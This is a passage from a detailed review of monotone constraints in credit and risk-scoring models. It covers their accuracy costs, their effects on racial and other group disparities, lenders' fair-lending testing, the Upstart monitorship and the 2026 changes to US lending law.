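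price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints.

To get error bars, Koklev redrew the test cases at random 1,000 times and scored both models on each redrawn set. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which Koklev reversed the direction of the constraints in XGBoost, one of the three programs.

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | AUC lost | AUC lost, directions reversed |
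|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (peer-to-peer loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer loans) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | about 4% |
| German Credit (consumer loans) | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% | 2.5% |

Constraints with correct directions barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. They reduced it most on the Polish data, where the model had 41 constraints and only about 350 bankruptcies in its training set. Koklev suggests that the number of constraints relative to the amount of data may matter more than the amount of data alone. This is plausible, but five datasets are too few to separate this effect from the other differences between them.

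The percentage drops in AUC also understate the loss, because a coin toss already scores 0.5. A 2.9 percent drop from an AUC of 0.90 is 0.026, or 6.5 percent of the model's 0.40 advantage over a coin toss. AUC also measures only ranking. On the Polish data, the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, got about 13 percent worse. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk would care more about the Brier score than about the ranking.

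Wang and Gupta used the same Taiwanese credit-card data. With two inputs, a constraint left test accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.60 percent against 81.55. With all 24 inputs and six constraints, accuracy fell from 82.02 to 80.86 percent. They attributed the drop to the randomness of the sample, because training accuracy had barely changed. That is hard to believe, because the test set had about 6,000 customers, and a drop of 1.16 points would be within two standard errors only if the two models gave different predictions for roughly one customer in five. Koklev's results on the same data also point to a small but real loss of accuracy, since the error bars excluded zero for all three programs.

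The financial effect of a small loss in performance depends on which customers the model gets wrong. Proksch (2020), in *From GLM to GBM*, a blog post for the software company H2O.ai, also used the Taiwanese data and assumed that a good customer brings in 20,000 Taiwan dollars and a delinquent one costs 100,000. On those assumptions, a fully constrained model with an AUC of 0.78 was worth 12.36 million and an unconstrained one with an AUC of 0.79 was worth 12.84 million. A third model, with constraints on only some inputs, also had an AUC of 0.79 but was worth 19.22 million. Its trees were much deeper, so the constraints may have had little to do with the difference, but the result shows that two models with the same AUC can make very different decisions.

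Koklev found that the constrained XGBoost model's Brier score on the Give Me Some Credit dataset was 0.5 percent worse than the unconstrained model's. He did not measure performance by group, so even this small average loss could fall mostly on a few people. If the two models did equally well for nine tenths of borrowers, the constrained model's score could be about 5 percent worse for the remaining tenth.

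### Constraints in the wrong direction

Sivaraman and colleagues worried that someone might impose monotonicity on inputs that should not have it. Koklev's test of reversed constraints shows how well an accuracy check would catch one form of this mistake. The models had to treat a higher income as a sign of higher risk, for example, or a longer payment delay as a sign of lower risk. Reversing the constraints raised XGBoost's average loss of AUC from 0.9 to 8.6 percent.

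Koklev reversed all the constraints together, which caused a 21.2 percent loss on Give Me Some Credit that would be hard to miss. On German Credit, which had only 300 test cases, Koklev could not distinguish the 2.5 percent loss from zero. A lender with that little data could set all four constraints in the wrong direction and see nothing conclusive in its accuracy figures. A single reversed constraint among forty would presumably be even harder to notice.

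An accuracy check cannot reveal an unfair constraint that fits the data. If claims rise with a trait that should not affect an insurer's prices, forcing prices to rise with that trait would reduce the model's accuracy little, if at all.

### Gaps between groups

In one of their three experiments, Wang and Gupta measured a gap between groups for models with and without constraints. They used 619,327 requests from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects. The models predicted which projects would earn the site's label "exciting", which depends partly on whether donors fund the project in full. Only 5.91 percent of projects had the label. The constraints kept a project's score from falling as the school's poverty level rises or as the project reaches more students.

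For every pair of the four poverty levels, Wang and Gupta subtracted the rate of favourable predictions for the poorer schools from the rate for the richer ones. They reported the largest difference, or zero if no richer level had a higher rate. This gap fell by 98 percent, from 0.00704 to 0.00017, in a model with just the two constrained inputs, and by 65 percent, from 0.00751 to 0.00261, in a model with 28 inputs. Among only the projects that turned out to be exciting, the gap fell by 95 percent with two inputs but by only 17 percent with 28, from 0.00397 to 0.00331. Wang and Gupta believe the benefit shrinks because their theoretical bounds get weaker as a model takes more inputs.

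The two-input result is less impressive than it looks because that model could barely tell exciting projects from others, with an AUC of 0.517 without constraints and 0.518 with them. The 28-input model, with an AUC of 0.746 either way, is a better guide to models that people would use. Its gap was under one percentage point even without constraints, although that is not trivial when so few projects are labeled exciting.

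More importantly, poverty was both a constrained input and the attribute that defined the groups. A lender that constrains income and then compares Black and white applicants does not get this direct benefit, because the constraint applies to income rather than race.

Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification*, did test that kind of case. They removed race and sex from the inputs, trained models that add up very small decision trees, each splitting on a single input, and then compared results across racial groups. They used two datasets, SimuCredit and COMPAS. SimuCredit contains simulated credit approvals. COMPAS, named after a commercial tool for scoring the risk of reoffending, contains real records of US defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years.

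| Dataset | Model | AIR, training data | AIR, test data | AUC, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimuCredit | unconstrained | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.818 |
| SimuCredit | monotone | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.830 |
| COMPAS | unconstrained | 0.573 | 0.590 | 0.733 |
| COMPAS | monotone | 0.571 | 0.554 | 0.732 |

On SimuCredit, the constraints moved the AIR slightly towards equality on the test data and slightly away from it on the training data. On COMPAS, the AIR fell by 0.002 on the training data and by 0.036 on the test data. These results come from single splits of the data and have no error bars. Because the effects differ this much between training and test data, the numbers are weak evidence of how the constraints affect the AIR.

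The constraints may not be the only difference between the two models. The monotone SimuCredit model had a higher AUC than the unconstrained one even on the training data, 0.841 against 0.821. A constraint only removes options from a model, so it should not improve the fit to the training data. Pangia and colleagues' method first cuts each input into ranges, then merges some of them, then fits the final model. The constraints affect where the cuts fall, and different cuts could account for some of the difference in AUC.

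The formula Pangia and colleagues print for the AIR divides the number of positive predictions in the protected group by the number in the reference group. Taken literally, this is a ratio of counts, not rates, so a protected group half the size of the reference group would score 0.5 even if both groups had identical rates. Group sizes don't depend on the model, so the proportional changes in AIR on the test data, a 2 percent rise on SimuCredit and a 6 percent fall on COMPAS, are the same under either definition. The AIR values themselves are less certain, and comparing them with a legal threshold would require checking the code first.

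In COMPAS, a positive prediction means that the defendant is expected to reoffend, so a low ratio would mean that the protected group gets fewer bad predictions, the opposite of what a low AIR means in lending. Pangia and colleagues do not state which racial group they coded as protected or whether they flipped the outcome before computing the ratio, so it is unclear which group the constraints hurt. If the figures are ratios of rates, the two groups moved further apart on the test data however the group and outcome were coded.

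For comparison, Pangia and colleagues also trained monotone models with a separate fairness constraint, which limits how much each input can reveal about race. For every input they compute

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the protected group that falls in range i and qᵢ is the share of the reference group. The sum is zero when both groups are spread over the ranges in the same way, and merging ranges brings it down. On SimuCredit, one setting of this constraint raised the test AIR from 0.624 to 0.852 and cut the AUC from 0.830 to 0.788. That is a far bigger change in the AIR than monotonicity produced. On COMPAS, the strictest setting reached only 0.709, and the AUC fell to 0.590, not far above a coin toss.

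### More weight on a suspect input

The constraints also changed which inputs the models relied on. In the COMPAS experiment, Pangia and colleagues required predicted risk to rise with the number of prior offences and with three counts of juvenile offences, and to fall with age. Prior offences and age became far more important to the model, while juvenile felonies became less important and juvenile misdemeanours lost all importance.

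This is probably because the inputs overlap. Someone with a juvenile record often has adult offences too, so the model can get much of the same information from either. If the unconstrained model predicted less risk for people with more juvenile misdemeanours, perhaps to offset something else, the constraint would flatten that relationship, and the prediction would depend more on the remaining inputs.

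A count of prior offences depends on policing as well as conduct. Suppose two men have each committed four offences, but police in one man's neighbourhood recorded three of them and police in the other's recorded one. If the men match on everything else, a model that is monotone in prior offences can never rate the man with three recorded offences as the lower risk. An unconstrained model would probably rank them the same way, since the outcome it learns to predict is also a recorded offence, which heavier policing makes more likely. But if the constraint makes the model give more weight to prior offences, the difference between the two men's scores may grow. Pangia and colleagues did not test this argument.

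The constraint in Wang and Gupta's résumé example helped because it opposed the bias. A constraint on prior offences acts in the same direction as the suspected bias, so it does not protect against it.

SimuCredit has a similar case. Pangia and colleagues mention mortgage size as an input whose influence a lender might want to limit for fairness. Mortgage size became far more important to the model once they required approvals to rise with it, but the AIR on the test data still rose slightly. More weight on a suspect input is therefore a reason to measure the gap again, but it does not show that the gap has grown.

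### A monotone model with a large racial gap

In *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*, Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020) trained models on about 160,000 US mortgages from 2018 and tested them on about 40,000 others. The models predicted whether a loan would be "high-priced", meaning that its annual rate was at least 1.5 percentage points above that of comparable loans. The inputs included income, property value, the size of the loan relative to that value, and debt relative to income. Anyone whose predicted probability of a high-priced loan was 0.2 or less counted as getting the favourable outcome.

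They compared a monotone boosted-tree model with an "explainable" neural network, whose structure makes it easier to inspect but which has no monotone constraints.

| Measure on test data | Monotone trees | Explainable network |
|---|---|---|
| AIR, Black to white | 0.776 | 0.743 |
| AIR, women to men | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Wrongly predicted high-priced, Black borrowers | 31.5% | 29.5% |
| Wrongly predicted high-priced, white borrowers | 15.0% | 12.0% |
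| AUC | 0.814 | 0.868 |

The monotone model gave Black borrowers the favourable outcome at about 78 percent of the rate for white borrowers. So a model that does not use race and satisfies sensible constraints on income and debt can still produce a large racial gap.

The table does not show whether the constraints made that gap larger or smaller, because it compares two different kinds of model. Gill and colleagues also trained an unconstrained tree model, which had an AUC of 0.828, but they ran the discrimination tests only on the two models in the table. They reasoned that the unconstrained models were not convincingly more accurate and carried more risks.

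Which model is preferable depends on whether one cares more about the number of Black borrowers treated wrongly or the ratio of error rates between Black and white borrowers. The network wrongly predicted high prices for fewer Black borrowers than the monotone trees did. But errors for white borrowers fell by a larger proportion, so the ratio rose from 2.10 with the trees to 2.45 with the network. *Summary of a Responsible Machine Learning Workflow*, three of whose four authors worked at H2O.ai, concluded that it was not clear whether either model would affect fairness in general.

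Proksch tested both a monotone and an unconstrained tree model for discrimination between men and women in the Taiwanese credit-card data. The AIR was 1.03 for both models. The gap between men's and women's rates of favourable outcomes was 2.11 percentage points with constraints and 2.38 without. The unconstrained model also had deeper trees, and Proksch gives no error bars. The unconstrained model showed so little disparity that the constraints had hardly any to amplify or reduce.

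### Pushed towards the average

Group averages can stay the same while individual scores change. Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, trained XGBoost on Lending Club loans with and without constraints and examined whose predicted risk changed. The constraints pulled predictions towards the mean, lowering high risks and raising low ones. Predicted risk fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, which the researchers think explains why the constrained model performed worse.

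They conclude that "in principle it would not harm people's access to credit". Two of them, De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, sound less sure in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*. They report that some borrowers whom the unconstrained model had rated low risk, often younger people with higher incomes, got a higher predicted risk under the constraints. They warn that such shifts may affect some demographic groups more than others, but give no figures by group.

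A pull towards the mean can reduce or increase access to credit, depending on the lender's cut-off. Suppose the average predicted risk is 20 percent and the constraints move every prediction a fifth of the way towards it. An applicant at 8 percent moves to 10.4, and one at 30 percent moves to 28. A lender that accepts risks up to 10 percent would now refuse both applicants, when before it would have accepted the first. If it accepts risks up to 29 percent, it would now lend to both, including the second applicant it would previously have refused. A cautious lender would therefore refuse more people after adding the constraints, unless it also moved its cut-off.

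An even pull like this would leave the ranking of applicants unchanged, so a lender with a fixed number of loans would make the same decisions. The pull on Lending Club borrowers was uneven, so some of them probably changed rank. Young, high-income borrowers are the most likely to have fallen in the ranking, but discrimination law was not written mainly to address this kind of disadvantage. The constrained model may also have corrected an overconfident score.

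### Amplification during training

A wrapper starts with whatever bias the trained model has, and training can amplify bias already in the data. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied when this happens in neural networks that classify images. Their study did not involve monotonicity.

They split the categories of pictures at random into a positive and a negative class, then inverted the colours of some pictures and treated inverted and non-inverted pictures as two groups. Inversion is unrelated to what a picture shows, so they could choose how strongly group and class were linked. They inverted positive pictures at a rate of ½ − ε and negative ones at a rate of ½ + ε. With ε = 0.2 and classes of equal size, 70 percent of the non-inverted pictures and 30 percent of the inverted ones are positive. If a trained network classifies 75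 percent of non-inverted pictures and 25 percent of inverted ones as positive, it has amplified the bias by 5 percentage points in each group.

The networks consistently amplified the bias in the data when ε was between 0 and ½, and they generally amplified it more as it grew, until it was close to its maximum. No amplification was possible at either extreme, because the data had no bias at ε = 0, and group and class already matched perfectly at ε = ½.

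In lending, a cut-off can have the same effect even when every score is accurate. Suppose 70 percent of applicants in one postcode repay and 50 percent in another, and the lender knows nothing else about them. Accurate scores would be 0.7 and 0.5, which carry the 20-point difference forward. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, it approves everyone in the first postcode and no one in the second, so the difference in approval rates is 100 points.

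Amplification also depended on how flexible the network was. Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers, their width and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network simple, and found the least amplification at intermediate flexibility. They suspect that a very limited network relies on whatever is easiest to detect, which here was the inversion, while a very flexible one uses group membership to become more confident in its answers. The weight decay that minimised amplification was nearly three times the value that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may end up with more amplification than necessary.

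A monotone constraint also limits what a model can fit. On this evidence, it could reduce amplification by preventing overfitting, or increase it by pushing the model towards an easy proxy. Hall and colleagues found amplification mainly where group was easier to recognise than class. This suggests a risk in lending, where repayment is hard to predict and a postcode may reveal a lot about race. But loan applications are very different from the inverted images in their study, so a direct test on credit data would be better evidence.

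If training has amplified a gap, the wrapper starts from the larger gap and adds its corrections to it. An auditor who compares only the original and wrapped scores would miss the amplification from training. To find it, the auditor also has to compare the original model's predictions with the recorded outcomes.

### What a test of the wrapper would need

Only Wang and Gupta, Pangia and colleagues and Proksch give a group measure for both a constrained and an unconstrained model.

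| Data | Groups | Measure | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School funding, 2 inputs | poverty level | largest gap in favour of richer schools | 0.00704 | 0.00017 |
| School funding, 28 inputs | poverty level | largest gap in favour of richer schools | 0.00751 | 0.00261 |
| SimuCredit, test data | race | AIR | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| COMPAS, test data | race | AIR | 0.590 | 0.554 |
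| Taiwan credit cards | sex | AIR | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Both large reductions were in the school data, where the constraint applied to the attribute that defined the groups. Where the groups were races or sexes and the constraints applied to other inputs, the ratio rose once, fell once and stayed the same once, changing by at most 6 percent. This is too little evidence to say whether monotone training usually helps or harms.

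A test of the wrapper would be easier to interpret than any of these comparisons, because the underlying model stays fixed and no weight can shift between inputs. Sivaraman and colleagues could have run one on Adult, their census dataset, by comparing the wrapper's average corrections for men and women. Such a test would answer the question they left open in their warning, for that dataset, if it covered both envelopes, counted how many people crossed a cut-off, and included error bars from Koklev's resampling method.

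## How lenders use monotone models and test them for discrimination

Lenders regularly use monotone models for credit scoring, partly because US lenders have to explain their refusals. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), requires a lender that turns someone down to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating only that the applicant's score was too low does not meet this requirement.

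With an unconstrained model, the true reason for a refusal can be absurd. In the envelope example, the network's score for an applicant falls from 0.72 to 0.65 as income rises from $40,000 to $50,000. A lender with a cut-off of 0.70 would accept this person at the lower income and refuse them at the higher one, so an accurate refusal letter would have to list too high an income among the reasons. Both envelopes remove this absurd reason, but the lower one does so by refusing more people. The applicant gets the loan at both incomes with the upper envelope and at neither with the lower.

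Lenders also have reason to use monotone models with payment records, because a borrower who starts paying bills sooner should not lose points for it. The supervisory guidance that Tan discusses is another reason, because it calls for sound and explainable models.

Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, has patented neural networks for this purpose. In one patent, engineers train a network, check how its risk score responds to each input, and adjust the network until every response is monotone. They can change the number of hidden units or layers, or remove inputs. The reasons for a refusal then come from the same network, based on how much each input affected the applicant's score.

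A later Equifax patent builds the condition into training by limiting the network's weights. When the weights along each path from an input to the score are multiplied, the product can't be negative. If each unit's output also never falls as its own input rises, raising the input cannot lower the score. This limit is stricter than necessary. For example, if the units were linear and an input reached the score by two paths with products of 0.20 and −0.05, the score would still rise by 0.15 for each one-point increase in the input, but the limit would rule that network out. Both designs train the model to be monotone rather than adding a wrapper, and neither condition involves comparing groups of people.

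### A constraint on age

US law contains a directional constraint of its own. Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age, provided that it does not assign a "negative factor or value" to the age of anyone who is 62 or older. An older applicant's age may not count for less than the lender's own experience warrants. It also may not count for less than the age of whichever younger group the lender favours most. For a score f that depends on age and other inputs x, this second condition is

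f(x, a) ≥ f(x, b) for every age a of 62 or more, every age b below 62, and every x.

Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 25 points to those aged 30 to 44, and 20 points to those aged 45 to 61. It must then give at least 25 points to applicants aged 62 or older, even if the lender's records show that older borrowers default as often as people in their fifties. A score that never fell with age would automatically satisfy this rule, but the rule is weaker than monotonicity in age because it allows the drop at 45. Like Wang and Gupta's constraint on grades, the rule can override the data.

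The rule covers age itself, but other inputs can still put older people at a disadvantage. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives gross income as an example. Some older applicants have untaxed income, so they have more to spend from $40,000 a year than someone with a taxed salary of the same amount. A model that is monotone in gross income can give both applicants the same score.

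### What lenders test

For race and sex, there is no comparable constraint on the direction of a score. The law forbids lenders to use these attributes or close proxies for them. Lawyers call such use disparate treatment. A separate doctrine, disparate impact, covers practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. The analysis has three steps, which determine whether the model causes a disproportionate adverse effect, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. The federal agency in charge of Regulation B rejected the doctrine in 2026, but lenders built their testing programmes around it.

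Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, give the first empirical account of those programmes. They interviewed 35 people, classed by main role as eleven engineers, ten vendors and other third parties, seven lawyers and seven regulators. The interviews covered lending models in general and took place before the 2026 change.

Everyone who worked at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. Typically, the lender first rates each model by its risk to consumers. Staff then check whether each input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness and whether it is highly correlated with a protected attribute. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs. Lenders usually also test the outcomes of models that approve or price loans, using measures such as the adverse impact ratio (AIR) or the standardised difference between groups' average scores. Outside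 mortgages, lenders rarely know an applicant's race, so they estimate it from surname and address.

A wrapper does not change a model's list of inputs, so a review of inputs would give the same result before and after wrapping. In the worked example, the upper envelope cut the approval ratio from 0.50 to 0.33, and only the outcome test could detect that drop. A lender that tests a model and then wraps it has not tested the scores it uses.

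The interviews revealed no common threshold for acting on a disparity. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that regulators had given no concrete metrics, and an engineer said any reasonable test would do. At one institution, staff compare a model's predictions for each group with that group's past default rates, and treat the model as low risk if it doesn't widen the difference between groups. This test can catch amplified bias but not bias carried forward. If one group defaulted more often because earlier lenders had charged it higher interest, a model that reproduced the difference exactly would pass.

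Some lenders test much less. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data because it was not sure what it would change. An engineer said firms mostly tested for race and sex, although the law also protects other groups. Companies that only sell credit scores fall outside these lending laws, which leaves lenders to check scores they did not build.

Many lenders also keep the people who build models away from data on race. A separate team runs the tests, and one engineer described builders who were told only that they had to change a model and didn't see the analysis. Such builders would probably choose between an upper and a lower envelope by checking which fits the training data better, as Sivaraman and colleagues did, and wouldn't know which groups gained or lost.

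### Searching for a less discriminatory model

When a test finds a disparity, many lenders look for another model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most of the people Black and colleagues asked about this used "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the original. Several interviewees thought drop-one analysis no longer worked for complex models, which is plausible because a flexible model can often reconstruct a missing input from the others.

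Gillis and colleagues turn the search into an optimisation problem. For an original model f₀, they look for the linear model f that has the smallest gap between groups, subject to

FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀).

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of applicants who would have repaid that the lender refuses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of would-be defaulters that it accepts. A solver searches the possible weights. If it finishes, it either returns the best linear model that meets both conditions or proves that none exists.

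They tried this on 10,459 credit records from the scoring company FICO, comparing people with and without a "thin file", meaning little credit history. A thin file is not a protected attribute, though lenders use it as a stand-in for one in internal audits. An ordinary logistic regression wrongly refused 52.3 percent of good borrowers overall, and this rate differed by 13.9 percentage points between the two groups. The solver found a model that cut the difference to 3.3 points, wrongful refusals to 50.9 percent, and wrongful approvals from 9.6 to 8.6 percent.

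The comparison makes the alternative look better than it is, because the solver fitted it to the same records used to measure these figures, while the original model was trained on other records. The problem is clearest in the German credit data, where the audit set had only 200 people. There the search found a model that refused no good borrowers, while the original refused 36.2 percent of them, so the new model had probably memorised some of the cases. Even so, the reduction in disparity carried over to fresh test data in 15 of 18 audits across three datasets.

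The search did not require monotonicity. A lender could add that requirement by forbidding negative weights on yes-or-no inputs such as "income above $40,000", and the solver would then search for the least discriminatory monotone model of this type. On the audit data, that model's gap could not be smaller than the smallest gap possible without the requirement, because the wider search also includes every monotone candidate. The difference between the two gaps would show how much requiring monotonicity increases the gap, much as Koklev measured its effect on accuracy.

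Lenders disagree most about how much performance they should give up to reduce disparities. Some of the people Black and colleagues interviewed knew of firms that tolerated no loss. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another asked why a lender that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it could not accept the same slip to reduce a disparity. The same question applies to monotone constraints, which lowered AUC by about 1 percent on Koklev's Taiwanese credit-card data. A lender that accepts this loss to avoid absurd refusal letters cannot easily reject a similar loss to reduce a disparity, although it can argue that the law requires the letters.

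In practice, the business side decides whether to use a fairer model. An engineer explained that executives may reject one as too costly if they accept the legal risk. Teams also measure performance differently, with some using AUC, others simple accuracy, and others a forecast of the dollars lost.

### The dispute over Upstart

The best public record of this argument concerns Upstart, a lending platform whose machine-learning model uses information about borrowers' education. In early 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that such data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but in December 2020 it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have the law firm Relman Colfax serve as independent monitor. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending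 Model* (2024) was the firm's fourth and last report.

The monitor found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. It did find that Black applicants were approved at lower rates, and the gap was both statistically and practically significant. A model can therefore pass a proxy test and still produce a racial gap. The monitor also cautioned that its method could miss proxies that form inside a model when several inputs combine.

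Some inputs were good at predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older, although the monitor had no evidence that this was the main reason they were useful to the model. Upstart said it already capped certain time-related inputs, and it made this a formal policy. A cap makes it harder for the model to single out older applicants, and it is compatible with a monotone constraint. Suppose a lender counts any credit history over 20 years as 20 years. If the score never falls as the counted years rise, it never falls as the real years rise either.

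Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever any tested group's AIR is below 0.90. Citing operating costs, it planned to use its newest search method only for ratios below 0.80. The monitor, Relman Colfax, wanted the company to use that method for ratios below 0.90 too, if it proved effective.

The monitor and Upstart could not agree on when an alternative model performs well enough. The monitor estimated the range in which the existing model was likely to perform and treated any alternative inside that range as workable. Upstart directly measured the difference in performance between the two models and calculated a margin of error for it.

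These approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose the existing model scores 80.0 for accuracy, with a likely range of 79 to 81, and a fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor would count the fairer model as workable. But if both models were tested on the same cases, an unlucky sample would lower both scores, so the margin of error on the difference could be as small as 0.2. Upstart would then conclude that the fairer model really is worse.

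Upstart's comparison is the better statistical test of whether a difference exists, but it doesn't settle the legal question of whether the difference matters. Relman Colfax found that one potential alternative was essentially indistinguishable from Upstart's model at predicting default alone, but Upstart's own measure also included early repayment, which affects what investors earn. If the monitor's range reflects sampling error, it narrows as the test data grow, so a lender with more data would have less room to choose a fairer model. A fixed tolerance, which some lenders already use, avoids this problem.

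The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. It also warned that a lender that requires a fairer model to perform as well as its current one would rarely, if ever, adopt one, because developers have already tuned the current model to score well on the chosen measure. Upstart said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

The monitor never recommended a specific replacement, because Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete. Lenders revise models often, so a lender that used a wrapper would have to remeasure the wrapper's effect on each group after every update.

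### What outsiders can see

Upstart was unusually open, and Relman Colfax doubted that many other companies would have shared as much. Even so, the safeguards for confidential data made the work much slower than an internal test.

Elsewhere, the best-informed outsiders are government examiners, who visit lenders and read their test results but keep what they learn confidential. Black and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy can encourage lenders to be frank with examiners. It also stops researchers from learning which methods work, and it can entrench weak methods that suit the industry. Their interviews are good evidence that testing routines exist and that staff fear examinations more than private lawsuits. The interviews are weaker evidence of how often lenders adopt fairer models, because interviewees may describe their own work generously and none came from a smaller lender.

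Even less is publicly known about monotone models. Neither the interviews nor the Upstart report compares racial disparities at a real lender with and without a monotone constraint.

### The law since April 2026

On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, summarises the new text as stating that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, the CFPB expects lower compliance costs but accepts that some consumers may face "reduced legal protections" or greater barriers to credit.

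The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes affects the age provision or the duty to give reasons. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so a lender that chose the lower envelope to refuse more applicants of one race would still break the law.

An agency's rule cannot settle whether ECOA itself covers disparate impact. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does. The Supreme Court has never decided the point for ECOA, though in 2015 it upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. In January 2026, HUD proposed removing its disparate impact regulations under that act and leaving the matter to the courts. The removal was still a proposal when HUD (2026) issued a further notice in August.

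Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington in May. The plaintiffs include companies that help lenders detect bias in their models, according to *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). One of these companies, BLDS, had worked on the Upstart monitorship. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The last brief is due by January 12, 2027, according to a later post on Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second suit on October 29, and their lawyers' organisation describes it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

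States may fill part of the gap. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

For now, a lender does not breach the revised Regulation B if its wrapper unintentionally widens a racial gap in credit-card approvals, although an applicant could still argue that the lender breaches ECOA. Lenders may keep testing in case the courts restore the old rule or a state sues. But a lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

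## Telling users what a model cannot do, and whether it helps

The results of lenders' tests for discrimination mostly stay inside a fair lending team. The 2020 warning by Sivaraman and colleagues was about what users know, and at a bank "users" could mean the organisation or its loan officers. The applicant doesn't use the model but has the most to lose from a wrong score.

### Three audiences

The organisation needs the most detail, including which inputs the developers constrained, who chose the direction of each constraint, and why. Tan notes that bank validation in the US already calls for separate documentation of every input, so lenders could record this there. The organisation also needs to know what range of values the guarantee covers. If a solver checked incomes only up to $200,000, the guarantee does not cover an applicant who earns $250,000.

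It should also ask how the developers established the guarantee. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on COMPAS, the records of US defendants, with a penalty that discouraged violations but did not rule them out. For one defendant, the predicted risk always moved in the right direction when they varied each of the four constrained inputs separately, but it moved in the wrong direction when they changed several together. Charts that vary one input at a time are a common check, and they can show no violations even when the model isn't monotone.

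For a wrapped model, the organisation needs to know which envelope it uses, and how often and by how much the envelope changes scores in each group. In the worked example with two postcodes, if the groups are the same size, the upper envelope raised one score in eight overall, but all the raised scores were in Group P, which was already ahead. The violation rates that Sivaraman and colleagues published don't supply these figures, because they count counterexamples on both sides and each envelope corrects only one side.

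The organisation also needs error rates by group for the final scores. A certificate of monotonicity for the mortgage model that Gill, Hall and colleagues tested would be accurate, but it would not show that the model made errors against Black borrowers at twice the rate it did against white borrowers.

A loan officer can do little with such rates when deciding on one application. It would help more to see whether the wrapper changed this applicant's score, what the original score was, and whether the applicant is unlike most people in the training data. The officer also needs to know that a proof about income does not show that the score is correct or that the model treats postcodes fairly.

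An applicant who is refused a loan needs to know why and what might change the result. A lender with a monotone model could truthfully write that a higher income never lowers the score, all else equal. Many people would take this as a promise that a pay rise will help, so the lender should add that a change in other inputs, such as a new job, can still lower the score. Group error rates won't help applicants improve their scores, but could help them decide whether to challenge a refusal.

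### What researchers disclose about their own methods

Liu and colleagues presented their method at NeurIPS 2020, the same conference as Sivaraman and colleagues. Their method trains a network with a penalty for violating monotonicity, uses a solver to check whether the network is monotone over the whole permitted range, and increases the penalty until the network passes. Their impact statement is very different from that of Sivaraman and colleagues. In about 50 words, Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could improve fairness, security and interpretability, and write that because it is fundamental research, they "do not foresee negative impact to the society implied by the algorithm directly".

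The word "directly" matters because two of their four datasets involve decisions with obvious social consequences. For COMPAS, they required the predicted risk of reoffending to rise with prior adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other convictions. For Lending Club loans, they required the predicted risk of default to rise with bankruptcies and with debt relative to income, and to fall with credit score, length of employment and annual income.

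Liu and colleagues list these directions in an appendix, which is more than many users of a commercial score would get, but they don't explain why they chose each one. They report accuracy only for all defendants together (68.8 percent on COMPAS) and not by race, although their references include the ProPublica investigation that accused the COMPAS tool of bias against Black defendants. Results by race would be especially useful because policing affects the constrained inputs.

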